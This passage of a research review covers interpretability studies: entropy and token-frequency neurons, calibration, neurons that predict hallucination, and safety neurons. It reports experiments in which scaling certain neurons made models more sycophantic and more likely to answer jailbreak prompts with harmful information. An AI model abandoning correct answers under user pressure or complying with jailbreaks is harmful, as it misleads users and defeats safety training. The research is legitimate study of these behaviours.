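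A year later, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues tested the mechanism by removing normalisation (*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, 2025). They replaced the changing divisor with a constant in one part of GPT-2 at a time, fine-tuning the model between replacements. The resulting models predicted text almost as well as the originals. Ablating any of the three strongest entropy neurons increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but made no difference in the version without normalisation. With a constant divisor, this is the expected result for a neuron that writes only to the null space. The experiment also showed that these neurons had no other important route to the output.

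### Token frequency neurons

When a prompt gives few clues, a sensible guess is to predict each token about as often as it occurs in text generally. This baseline is the unigram distribution. Stolfo and colleagues measured how far a model's output was from it using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(P_{\text{freq}} \parallel P_{\text{model}}) = \sum_i P_{\text{freq}}(i)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{freq}}(i)}{P_{\text{model}}(i)}$$

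The divergence between the model's predictions and the general token frequencies is 0 when the two distributions are identical. In Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, the divergence tended to be smaller when entropy was higher, so the model's predictions move closer to those frequencies as they become less certain.

Token frequency neurons control this drift directly, by adding to each logit an amount proportional to the logarithm of the token's frequency. Suppose three tokens make up 60%, 30% and 10% of all text, the prompt carries no information, and the model adds $c$ times the log frequency to otherwise equal logits:

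| $c$ | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1.5 | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.74 |

The output matches the frequencies when $c$ = 1 and favours the common token too much when $c$ = 1.5. Lowering $c$ from 1.5 to 1 brings the output closer to general frequencies by suppressing the common token. Neuron 417 in Pythia 410M's last layer seems to do this. Its value vector suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, yet higher activation moves the output towards the unigram distribution. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

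They identified these neurons with another pair of ablations. After removing a neuron, they restored the logits' original component along the frequency direction and measured how much of the effect on the loss remained. Some neurons in Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small depended substantially on that direction, which accounted for about 0.6 of their effect on the loss in Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Small, entropy neurons changed the distance from the unigram distribution much more than frequency neurons did, so frequency neurons may not matter equally in every model.

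Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, argue that the neurons are only "surface manifestations" of something simpler, a single direction in the stream that the unembedding matrix translates into approximate log frequencies. They found it in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with 0.4 to 405 billion weights. Projecting the final state onto this direction gives a number $\lambda$, which plays the same role as $c$ in the table. On Wikipedia text, $\lambda$ falls as a passage continues and jumps where the researchers spliced in a different article. It stays high when the words are shuffled, so it depends on the information in the context rather than the context's length.

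The neurons count as surface manifestations partly by definition, because Stolfo and colleagues selected them for acting along the frequency direction. The direction is still easier to find than the neurons, and it also captures the effects of attention heads. But we can't tell from the direction alone which components set $\lambda$ on a given input, so the neuron-level search is still useful.

Liu and colleagues also changed $\lambda$ while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved 1,536 GSM8K problems. Multiplying $\lambda$ by 0.65 at every token removed 14.3% of the errors, or about 27 problems given the reported starting accuracy of 87.7%. In one problem, the original model left the host of a party out of its count. After "There are 4 friends", it gave "invited" a probability of 16% but ranked a comma higher. With $\lambda$ lowered, "invited" ranked first, and the model then counted the host.

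Changes of the same size along a random direction only lowered accuracy, which supports the choice of direction. The size of the gain is less certain, because 0.65 was the best of several values tested on the same problems. In a wider test, all nine models improved at their best setting, but only two of the improvements were statistically significant.

### Repeated text

Stolfo and colleagues examined entropy neurons most closely on repeated text. They ran GPT-2 Small on 100 tokens of web text followed by the same 100 tokens. Attention heads called induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, so the model becomes very confident in the second half. Four of the six entropy neurons changed their activation substantially there. When the researchers held neuron 2378 down to its average activation from the first half, entropy fell by up to 70%, which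 means the neuron had been limiting the model's confidence.

In natural text with a repeated run of six tokens, the same operation reduced entropy by up to 20%. Another neuron, 2870, is strongly active only during the first few repeated tokens. This fits the uncertainty at that point about whether the repetition will continue. For example, after "Mr. Smith", a later "Mr." may introduce someone else.

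The researchers then tested whether induction heads drive these neurons. They forced the strongest head to attend only to the first token, which in effect turns it off, and neuron 2378's average activation dropped from about 9 to 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over the repeated half, the activation stayed near 8. The neuron therefore depends mostly on a general signal that copying is under way, rather than on which token the head is copying. Inserting this average output during the first half had little effect, so other components must contribute to the signal.

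Token frequency neurons had the opposite effect in Pythia 410M. Several became more active in the repeated half, and ablating three of them, including neuron 417, raised entropy. Neuron 417 usually makes predictions less certain by suppressing common tokens. But when the model is about to copy a rare word, common words are the main alternatives, so suppressing them leaves more probability for the copy.

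### When the prompt contradicts memory

If entropy neurons restrain copying, they might also affect whether a model favors its prompt over what it learned in training. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Copying Modulation* with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can complete the sentence with "Italy", copied from the prompt, with "France", learned in training, or with something else. The researchers mean-ablated the entropy neurons in the last layer and compared the result with ablating 100 random sets of neurons of the same size.

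When 12 neurons were ablated in Phi-1.5, the model switched to the copied answer on 0.4% of the prompts it had answered from memory, compared with 0.2% when random neurons were ablated. Where it had given neither answer, it switched to copying on 2.5% of prompts, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. It also switched from the copied answer to the memorised one in 0.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random neurons.

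Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons play a significant role in suppressing copying. The effect is larger than chance in Phi-1.5, but more than 99% of the memorised answers stayed the same, so in practice these neurons do not determine whether the model answers from the prompt or from memory. The evidence is also weaker for some models. The overall rate of switching was around the 99th percentile of the random sets for Phi-1.5, GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B, but around the 91st for Mistral-7B and the 92nd for Pythia-1.4B.

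The mechanism predicts small effects here. The models always output the most likely token, and dividing all the logits by the same number can't change which one that is. Any change in the output must come from the neurons' small direct effects on particular tokens, or from the constant offsets that some models add after normalising. Recording the *probabilities* of "Italy" and "France" would better test whether entropy neurons make a model less sure of what it copies.

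### Base models and chat models

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes severe overconfidence in post-trained models, but notes that their base models often remain well calibrated. Changes to entropy neurons could in principle explain this difference.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) looked for such changes by comparing base models with their instruction-tuned or further post-trained versions. In each model's last layer, the study took the quarter of neurons with the longest value vectors and kept the ten with the lowest logit variance. The lists for base and post-trained models overlapped heavily, and the shared neurons had similar vector lengths and variances in both. The study concludes that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

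That conclusion goes too far, because the comparison covers only output weights. If post-training changes earlier layers, a neuron can become far more active even though its value vector stays the same. Nobody ablated the neurons in either version to compare their effects. The selection may also have missed the relevant neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. In the closely related Llama-3-8B, Tighidet and colleagues found that the neurons writing to the null space had relatively short value vectors, so they dropped length as a criterion.

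The frequency direction seems to change with post-training. Liu and colleagues compared 13 models trained further on reasoning or mathematics with their base versions, and $\lambda$ was significantly closer to zero in 12 of the further-trained models. This shows that these models rely less on general token frequencies, but it doesn't show whether their confidence is justified.

### Entropy and calibration

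A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of all the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% should be correct. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), the most common measure in deep learning is expected calibration error. In practice, researchers usually sort $N$ answers into groups by confidence and calculate

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert$$

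where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$. If a model gives all its answers a confidence of 90% and gets 70% of them right, its error is 0.20.

The same change in entropy can improve or worsen calibration. In the toy example, the entropy neuron lowers A's probability from 91% to 74%. If A is correct in 74% of such cases, the neuron reduces the calibration error from 0.17 to 0. If A is correct in 91% of them, the neuron increases the error from 0 to 0.17. Measuring entropy alone therefore doesn't show whether the neuron improves calibration.

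Baroni and colleagues measured calibration for next-token prediction in ordinary text. In GPT-2 Medium, removing normalisation raised the calibration error from about 0.02 to 0.034 and lowered average entropy from 2.86 to 2.53. Disabling the entropy neurons may have contributed, but fine-tuning without normalisation changed the entire network, and Baroni and colleagues think overconfidence increased too much for these neurons to be the only cause.

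Calibration on questions is harder to connect to a single token. "Austin" and "The capital is Austin" start differently, so a model that is certain of the answer can still have high entropy at the first token. *Semantic Entropy Neurons*, by Han, Kossen and colleagues, distinguishes this uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that base models will be calibrated over the meanings of their answers, without special training, when they can predict from the question how those answers will be distributed. It also predicts that reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning can break this calibration.

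None of these experiments shows that entropy neurons or token frequency neurons affect calibration when a model answers questions. Stolfo and colleagues left question answering to future work, and Tighidet and colleagues recorded which answer a model gave but did not compare its confidence with its accuracy. Multiple-choice questions would be a good first test because the answer is a single letter, so wording hardly matters. Researchers could ablate the entropy neurons in a base model and its chat version, check that accuracy stays the same, and compare the change in calibration error with the change from ablating other last-layer neurons. If entropy neurons improve calibration in general, ablating them should increase calibration error across many subjects, including those where the model is often wrong.

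## Neurons that predict hallucination

A hallucination is an answer that sounds plausible but is false or has no support. For example, a model asked who manufactures "volor pri octacap", a medicine that doesn't exist, may name a company. Output token probabilities don't reliably reveal hallucinations, because a model can assign high probability to a false answer. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched the MLP blocks for neurons whose activity differs between true and false answers. They report that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict hallucinations, and call them H-Neurons. They also claim that these neurons make a model comply too readily with its user, and that they exist before instruction tuning.

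### Always right or always wrong

The training data came from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. Gao and colleagues asked a model each question ten times, sampling at random so that the answers could vary. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it answered wrongly all ten times without ever declining to answer. GPT-4o then marked the tokens that contained the answer, so in "The capital is Austin" only "Austin" would count.

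This filter removes lucky guesses and random slips, but the two groups it leaves contain different questions. Questions that a model always gets wrong probably concern more obscure people and places. A neuron that responds to unfamiliar names could therefore separate the groups without helping to produce the false answers. Dong, Yan and colleagues, studying long chains of reasoning, compared right and wrong answers to the same question. That comparison would avoid the problem here, but the filter discards every question that has both right and wrong answers.

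The ten wrong answers to a question can also all be different. In that case the model has no stable false belief, and a classifier might detect only the model's uncertainty.

### How much one neuron contributes

A neuron with a high activation may still add little to the residual stream if its value vector is short. Gao and colleagues therefore used a score called CETT, which divides the length of the neuron's contribution by the length of the whole block's output:

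$$\text{CETT}_i = \frac{\lVert a_i v_i \rVert}{\lVert \text{MLP}(x) \rVert}$$

Take the toy block with three neurons, whose contributions of (2, 0), (−2, 4) and (0, 0) add up to (0, 4):

| Neuron | Contribution | Length | CETT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| 2 | (−2, 4) | 4.47 | 4.47/4 = 1.12 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

In the example, the scores add up to 1.62 because neurons 1 and 2 partly cancel each other out. The score is therefore not a true fraction of the information flow that comes from the neuron, although Gao and colleagues describe it that way.

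CETT also ignores the sign of the activation, so a gated neuron could have a high score on many false answers while promoting a token in some and suppressing it in others.

### A classifier that keeps few neurons

For each response, Gao and colleagues averaged every neuron's CETT over the answer tokens and, separately, over the remaining tokens. The 2,000 responses therefore provided 4,000 training examples, which should have these labels:

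| | Correct response | Hallucinated response |
|---|---|---|
| Answer tokens | 0 | 1 |
| Other tokens | 0 | 0 |

With this scheme, a neuron that is active throughout a response, or during any factual answer, is of little use to the classifier. But the formula in the paper reverses the top row, assigning 1 to the answer tokens of correct responses and 0 to those of hallucinated ones. The December 2025 revision still contains this formula, along with a sentence describing the target as neurons that are more active on faithful outputs. A classifier trained that way would give positive weights to neurons associated with true answers. The error is probably only in the text, because the detailed written rule, the diagram of the method and the name H-Neurons are all consistent with the labels in the table.

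The classifier is a logistic-regression probe with an L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda \sum_i |\theta_i|$ to the training loss, where $\theta_i$ is the weight on neuron $i$. This penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. The H-Neurons are the neurons with positive weights, so a larger contribution from them raises the predicted probability of a hallucination.

The choice of $\lambda$ determines how many neurons remain. Gao and colleagues chose the value that maximised the sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out examples and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. The selection therefore favours sets of neurons that both predict hallucination and can be suppressed without making the model worse at trivia.

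### Detection in six models

For the test, the researchers sampled one response per question and balanced the true and false answers, so guessing would be right half the time. They compared a classifier trained on the H-Neurons with one trained on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the results for random neurons in brackets.

| Model | Share of neurons | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | Invented entities |
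|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.035% | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.001% | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.010% | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.018% | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002% | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
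| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.001% | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

NQ-Open contains general questions and BioASQ biomedical ones. The classifiers weren't trained on either dataset, so their accuracy on both is good evidence that the neurons' signal isn't specific to TriviaQA. In Llama-3.1-8B, 0.002% of the neurons is only about nine.

That model is also the exception to the claim that H-Neurons always beat random ones. On invented entities its classifier was right 43.1% of the time, which is below both chance and the random neurons' 50.6%. Accuracy alone can't show whether the classifier ranks the answers badly or ranks them reasonably well but draws the line between true and false in the wrong place.

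The high scores on invented entities are also hard to interpret. The only truthful response to a question about an invented entity is that it doesn't exist or is unfamiliar, so a classifier could score well just by distinguishing refusals from answers. This may explain why even a classifier using random neurons reached 80.9% in Mistral-7B.

On TriviaQA, randomly chosen neurons also scored above 50% in every model, so some of the relevant information is available outside the selected set. A comparison with the output probabilities would also have been useful, since a neuron-based detector is worth having only if it adds information that those probabilities lack.

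### Scaling the neurons up and down

Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of H-Neurons by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 3 to find out what the neurons do. They hypothesized that H-Neurons drive *over-compliance*, a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth, safety or integrity. On this view, a model invents an answer because the user expects one, and the same tendency should appear beyond factual questions, whenever a model ought to push back.

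They tested this on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Situation | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | A question with a false premise, such as one about a cat's feathers | Answering without correcting the premise |
| FaithEval | A passage containing fabricated information | Giving the passage's answer |
| Sycophancy | The user replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Changing a correct answer to a wrong one |
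| Jailbreak | 390 forbidden questions, each inside a prompt designed to get around safety training | Giving harmful information |

Compliance generally rose with $\alpha$ on all four, with an average slope of about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of $\alpha$, compliance rose by around 9 and 7 points over the whole range. The rise wasn't always steady. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, sycophancy rose and then fell as $\alpha$ grew, which Gao and colleagues attribute to strong scaling pushing the model into unusual internal states.

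They also suggest that larger models are more robust to the intervention. But they scaled a different share of neurons in each model, from 0.001% to 0.035%, so size isn't the only difference between the larger and smaller models.

The larger problem is that they don't report scaling random neurons, although they used random neurons as a baseline for detection. Tripling the activation of any group of neurons might make a model worse in general. A damaged model could miss more false premises, give more wrong answers when challenged and lose some of its learned refusals, so general damage could also explain three of the four results, and more simply than over-compliance does.

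The rise on FaithEval is harder to explain as damage to the model, because a damaged model should be worse at picking out the answer that a passage supports. This suggests a more specific effect. However, FaithEval's own scoring treats the passage's answer as correct, and users often want a model to follow a supplied document, so relying more on the prompt isn't necessarily a fault.

Gao and colleagues write that simply suppressing or amplifying these neurons isn't enough for effective control, and that researchers would need better interventions to reduce hallucinations without making the model less helpful.

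### Before instruction tuning

The claim about origins rests on a test in which Gao and colleagues applied the classifiers they had trained on the instruction-tuned models, unchanged, to the corresponding base models. Activations can grow or shrink during instruction tuning, which would make the original threshold between true and false useless. They therefore used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't depend on a fixed threshold.

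AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. If three hallucinated answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two correct answers score 0.5 and 0.2, the hallucinated answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and a value below 0.5 means that the classifier tends to score correct answers higher than hallucinated ones.

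All six base models scored clearly above 0.5 on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ, and the two Mistral models exceeded 0.86 on TriviaQA. Gao and colleagues also measured how much instruction tuning had changed each neuron's weights, and ranked all neurons from the most changed (0) to the least changed (1). If tuning had changed H-Neurons as much as other neurons, their average rank would be about 0.5. It was about 0.97 in Mistral-Small but as low as 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models, which indicates only a slight tendency to change less than other neurons. The measure covers a neuron's value vector and one of its two sets of input weights, but not its gate weights.

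Gao and colleagues conclude that hallucination originates in pre-training, where a model learns to continue text fluently whether or not the continuation is true. The results show that the neurons already carried predictive information at that stage, but not that they already caused false answers, because nobody scaled them in the base models. The comparison with chance is also a weak test, because random neurons predicted hallucination better than chance in the instruction-tuned models and might do the same in base models.

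### Other subjects or other tasks

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) went beyond factual question sets such as TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ. They tested five models with 3 to 8 billion weights on 1,000 questions from each of six domains. For each domain, they trained a separate L1 classifier and tested it on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain but 0.563 across domains. Every model showed a drop, ranging from 0.16 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.29 in Phi-3.5-mini.

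These are the AUROC scores averaged over the five models:

| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
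| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

Vaddi and Vaddi infer that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons, so a detector needs retraining for each domain. Retraining is sound practical advice, but the domains differ in task format as well as knowledge. Only the general questions, from TriviaQA, call for a free-form answer. The legal and science tests are multiple choice, the financial test asks the model to label the sentiment of a sentence, and the moral and code tests have two possible answers. Vaddi and Vaddi also count every wrong answer as a hallucination, even labelling a neutral sentence as positive, which many people would call a mistake rather than a hallucination.

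Classifiers transferred fairly well between only one pair of domains, law and science. Those trained on legal questions scored 0.698 on science, and those trained on science scored 0.722 on law. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both subjects involve structured logical reasoning. But these are also the only two multiple-choice tests, so the classifiers could be using signals related to choosing among options.

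Some classifiers did far worse than chance in a new domain. In Nemotron-4B, the classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret this as evidence that the same neurons have opposite roles in the two domains. A simpler possible explanation is that the model says "yes" too often when asked whether code is vulnerable and "no" too often when asked whether an action is wrong. A neuron that is active whenever the model says "yes" would then predict errors on code and correct answers on moral questions, even if it had nothing to do with hallucination. Testing the classifier only on answers where the model said "yes" would rule this out.

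Individual entries are also noisy, because the test sets had 26 to 264 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B on financial sentences, the AUROC is 0.890 in the paper's main results but 0.662 in its robustness analysis. The gap between the averages, 0.783 and 0.563, is much more reliable than any single entry.

The wording of the prompt affected which neurons the classifier selected. When Vaddi and Vaddi asked Phi-3.5-mini to think step by step on the general questions, the classifier selected 171 neurons, up from 71.

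Vaddi and Vaddi also repeated the scaling experiment on 200 held-out questions per domain in three models, this time with random neurons as a control. Switching the selected neurons off changed the hallucination rate within a domain by 0.2 percentage points, and tripling their activations changed it by less than 0.1. Neither change was statistically significant. Scaling random neurons had practically no effect either. They conclude that the selected neurons are good markers of hallucination, but that intervening on them is a poor way to change it.

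Unlike the original CETT, their version keeps the sign of the activation and does not divide by the block's output. Some of the neurons they scaled might therefore not have qualified under the original method.

### A medical signal spread over many neurons

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about control in medicine. They tested three medical models and the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 21,000 questions each from four datasets. They trained a probe on each layer at the point where the model starts to answer, rather than searching the whole network, and reported the best layer. Using CETT instead of raw gate outputs barely changed the results.

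The probes reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86. Probes limited to a few dozen neurons worked better with carefully selected neurons than with random ones. This difference disappeared by about 300 neurons, and 500 random neurons from the layer did almost exactly as well as the best probe. Vankadaru and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread redundantly over many neurons.

This conclusion needs a qualification, because the datasets differ enormously in difficulty. Meditron-7B gave wrong answers to 74% of the questions in MedQA, which come from medical licensing exams, but to only 5% of those in an automatically generated set based on research articles from PubMed. A probe could therefore score well just by recognising where a question came from. The published counts make it possible to calculate the AUROC of a classifier that knows only the dataset and scores every question by that dataset's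 error rate:

| Model | Best probe | 500 random neurons | Dataset alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.67 |

Most of the apparent success of the Meditron and PMC-LLaMA detectors could come from distinguishing exam questions from research questions, which almost any set of a few hundred neurons could probably do. The results within single datasets fit this explanation. On MedQA, Meditron's detector scored 0.58 and PMC-LLaMA's 0.59, not much better than chance, while Llama's scored 0.79. Llama's detector also scored 0.86 on MedMCQA, another set of exam questions. The evidence for a readable and redundant signal is therefore good for Llama but weak for Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, two of the three medical models.

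Llama's probe also did better than its output token probabilities, which gave an AUROC of 0.76. The original study didn't make this comparison. The result suggests that activations contain information about errors that the output probabilities don't.

Vankadaru and colleagues changed activations at the best layer, in the neurons with the highest CETT scores and along two directions that separate hallucinated from correct answers. They compared the effects with those of controls such as random neurons and unrelated directions. Changing the selected neurons shifted the results by 1.2 percentage points, and changing random neurons shifted them by 0.8, a difference of 0.42 points (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.96). Stronger interventions didn't help.

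None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage over the controls after correction for multiple tests. Some of these tests had little chance of detecting an advantage because they included fewer than 50 hallucinations. The confidence interval, which is more informative than the count of significant results, is consistent with a small real effect, but hardly with one above a percentage point. This interval applies only to changes in one layer at a time, whereas H-Neurons can come from any layer.

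### Five tests for a set of neurons

In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues published the most direct check, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B, one of the original six models, and in its medical relative, MedGemma 4B. They then ran five tests on the selected neurons, each with a threshold at which the result should raise doubts about localisation. The results below are for Gemma 3 4B. Where three numbers are given, they are for TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, in that order.

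| Test | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with neurons outside the set | More than about 30% have a partner with a correlation above 0.7 | 7 of 10, 8 of 8, 4 of 4 |
| Stability when the training data are resampled | Average Jaccard overlap below 0.7 | 0.47, 0.69, 0.45 |
| Agreement between L1 and L2 penalties | Less than 50% of neurons in common | 10%, 25%, 0% |
| Intervention on random neurons from the same layers | Random neurons have a similar effect | TriviaQA accuracy: 47.2% with H-Neurons off, 48.2% for random neurons |
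| Overlap between datasets and models | Jaccard overlap near 0 | 0.29 for TriviaQA and BioASQ, 0.08 for TriviaQA and NQ-Open, 0 for BioASQ and NQ-Open |

The first three tests address the same weakness of an L1 penalty, which tends to keep one neuron and discard the others when several carry nearly the same information. An L2 penalty, which uses squared weights, spreads the weight across all of them. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close partner that the classifier had left out. Cavus and colleagues don't report how many randomly chosen neurons have such a partner, so it is unclear whether H-Neurons are unusual. Even without that comparison, the close substitutes are a problem for the claim that *these particular neurons* carry the signal.

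The stability scores are better than they look. For sets of ten neurons, a Jaccard overlap of 0.47 means that two runs share about six, out of 348,160 candidates. Vaddi and Vaddi found a nearly identical average of 0.467 when they retrained their classifiers with different random seeds. The procedure repeatedly selects some of the same neurons, but several of the ten are likely to change from one run to the next.

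The overlap between datasets is also well above chance. Four neurons appeared in the lists for both TriviaQA and BioASQ, and three appeared in both Gemma's list for TriviaQA and MedGemma's list for BioASQ. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 was in both overlaps, which makes it a good candidate for a single-neuron experiment. No neuron appeared in all three of Gemma's lists.

Detection was much more robust than the lists of neurons. Gemma's classifiers used four to nine neurons and reached an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. Without retraining, the TriviaQA classifier scored 0.868 on BioASQ and 0.721 on NQ-Open. The classifier trained on NQ-Open scored 0.809 on BioASQ, although the two datasets' lists had no neuron in common, so different small sets of neurons can carry much the same signal.

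The classifier trained on BioASQ ranked TriviaQA answers somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.626, but it was no better than guessing at deciding which answers were hallucinated. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hallucinated answers and its accuracy on correct ones, was 0.502. A detector like this would need a new decision threshold for each kind of question.

Cavus and colleagues say that their results exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but the comparison mixes two measures. Their gap of 0.311 on TriviaQA is the AUROC minus 0.5, while the original gap of 0.149 is the difference in accuracy between H-Neurons and random neurons. On a comparable measure, the replication did slightly worse on TriviaQA, with a balanced accuracy of 71.2% against the original 76.9% for the same model.

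The two studies also define hallucination differently. Gao and colleagues excluded questions that the model declined to answer, whereas Cavus and colleagues treated a refusal as an incorrect answer. Under the second definition, a model that declined the same question ten times would count as hallucinating, so some of the very high score on BioASQ may come from recognising refusals.

### Does suppression do more than random interference?

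Cavus and colleagues report that suppressing H-Neurons has a significant effect that suppressing random neurons doesn't reproduce, and they regard the original claim about control as confirmed. Their numbers don't support this. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 questions, averaged over five random seeds.

| Model and dataset | Unchanged | H-Neurons off | H-Neurons doubled | Random neurons |
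|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

On TriviaQA, switching off the H-Neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and the same intervention on random neurons lowered it by 1.4, more than half as much. The difference is one point, or five questions out of 500. On BioASQ, the intervention on random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as the one on H-Neurons, and in the opposite direction.

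Cavus and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare the suppressed and unchanged models, based on the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. The p-values were below 0.001 for TriviaQA and 0.026 for BioASQ. This shows that suppressing H-Neurons affects accuracy, but not that they matter more than other neurons. To show that, they would have to compare suppressing H-Neurons with suppressing random neurons, using several random sets to see how much the results vary. They give a margin of error for every condition except the random one.

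It is also puzzling that switching off H-Neurons lowered accuracy in both models, since this might be expected to raise accuracy if the neurons cause false answers. Doubling their activations lowered accuracy too, as one would expect from any disturbance to the network. Gao and colleagues scaled only neurons with positive weights in the classifier, while Cavus and colleagues also selected those with negative weights, which indicate correct answers. The replication didn't measure other abilities, so, as Cavus and colleagues acknowledge, it can't rule out that the model got worse overall.

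Accuracy isn't a good test of over-compliance. If suppression made a model more willing to say "I don't know", the model would give fewer false answers but also lose some correct guesses, so its accuracy would fall. When refusals count as incorrect, this drop looks the same as a loss of knowledge.

### Compliance still needs a re-test

Detection on factual questions is the part of the original work that has held up best. A few neurons selected on TriviaQA also predict errors on other sets of factual questions, and an independent group has replicated this in one of the same models. The signal doesn't carry over well to classification and multiple-choice tasks. The idea that a unique set of neurons carries this signal has not held up, because other neurons can replace the selected ones with little loss.

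There is also some outside support for an origin in pre-training. Ferrando and colleagues (2025), cited by Cavus and colleagues, used SAEs to find directions that represent whether a model knows about a person or thing. Mechanisms found in base models also affected the behaviour of chat models. Unlike Gao and colleagues' comparison of base and instruction-tuned models, this experiment included interventions, but it concerns learned features, not H-Neurons.

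The re-tests and the original study measured different effects of intervening on these neurons. All three re-tests measured changes in how often a model answers correctly, and found effects that were tiny or no clearer than those of random neurons. Gao and colleagues measured changes in how readily a model accepts a false premise, a misleading passage, a user's doubts or a harmful request. None of the re-tests repeated those four benchmarks, so it remains plausible that these neurons control over-compliance, but this hypothesis is supported by only one study, which had no random control.

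A better experiment would scale three groups of neurons on the same benchmarks: the H-Neurons, their closely correlated partners, and random neurons from the same layers with similar CETT scores. It would count correct answers, false answers and refusals separately, and include an unrelated test of ability. If H-Neurons drive over-compliance, suppressing them should mainly turn false answers into refusals, while suppressing the random neurons should not. If suppressing the correlated partners has the same effect, then a larger group of neurons drives the behaviour, and the classifier picked only a few of them.

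## Neurons behind safe behaviour after safety training

Gao and colleagues reported that amplifying hallucination neurons made models more willing to give harmful information, something developers try to prevent through safety training. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons responsible for the effect of that training. They compared a model before and after safety training, then copied activations from the trained version into the untrained one. Copying the activations of about 5% of the neurons was enough to bring the untrained version to roughly 90% of the trained version's safety score. They repeated this claim in the revised version of the paper, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

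### Comparing a model before and after

Chen and colleagues experimented on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, using three versions of each: a base model, an instruction-tuned version and a safety-trained version. They trained the instruction-tuned version on about 110,000 conversations between people and chatbots. To make the safety-trained version, they then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), using about 42,500 pairs of responses in which people had marked the more harmful one. DPO trains a model on preferences without the separate reward model that reinforcement learning from human feedback usually uses.

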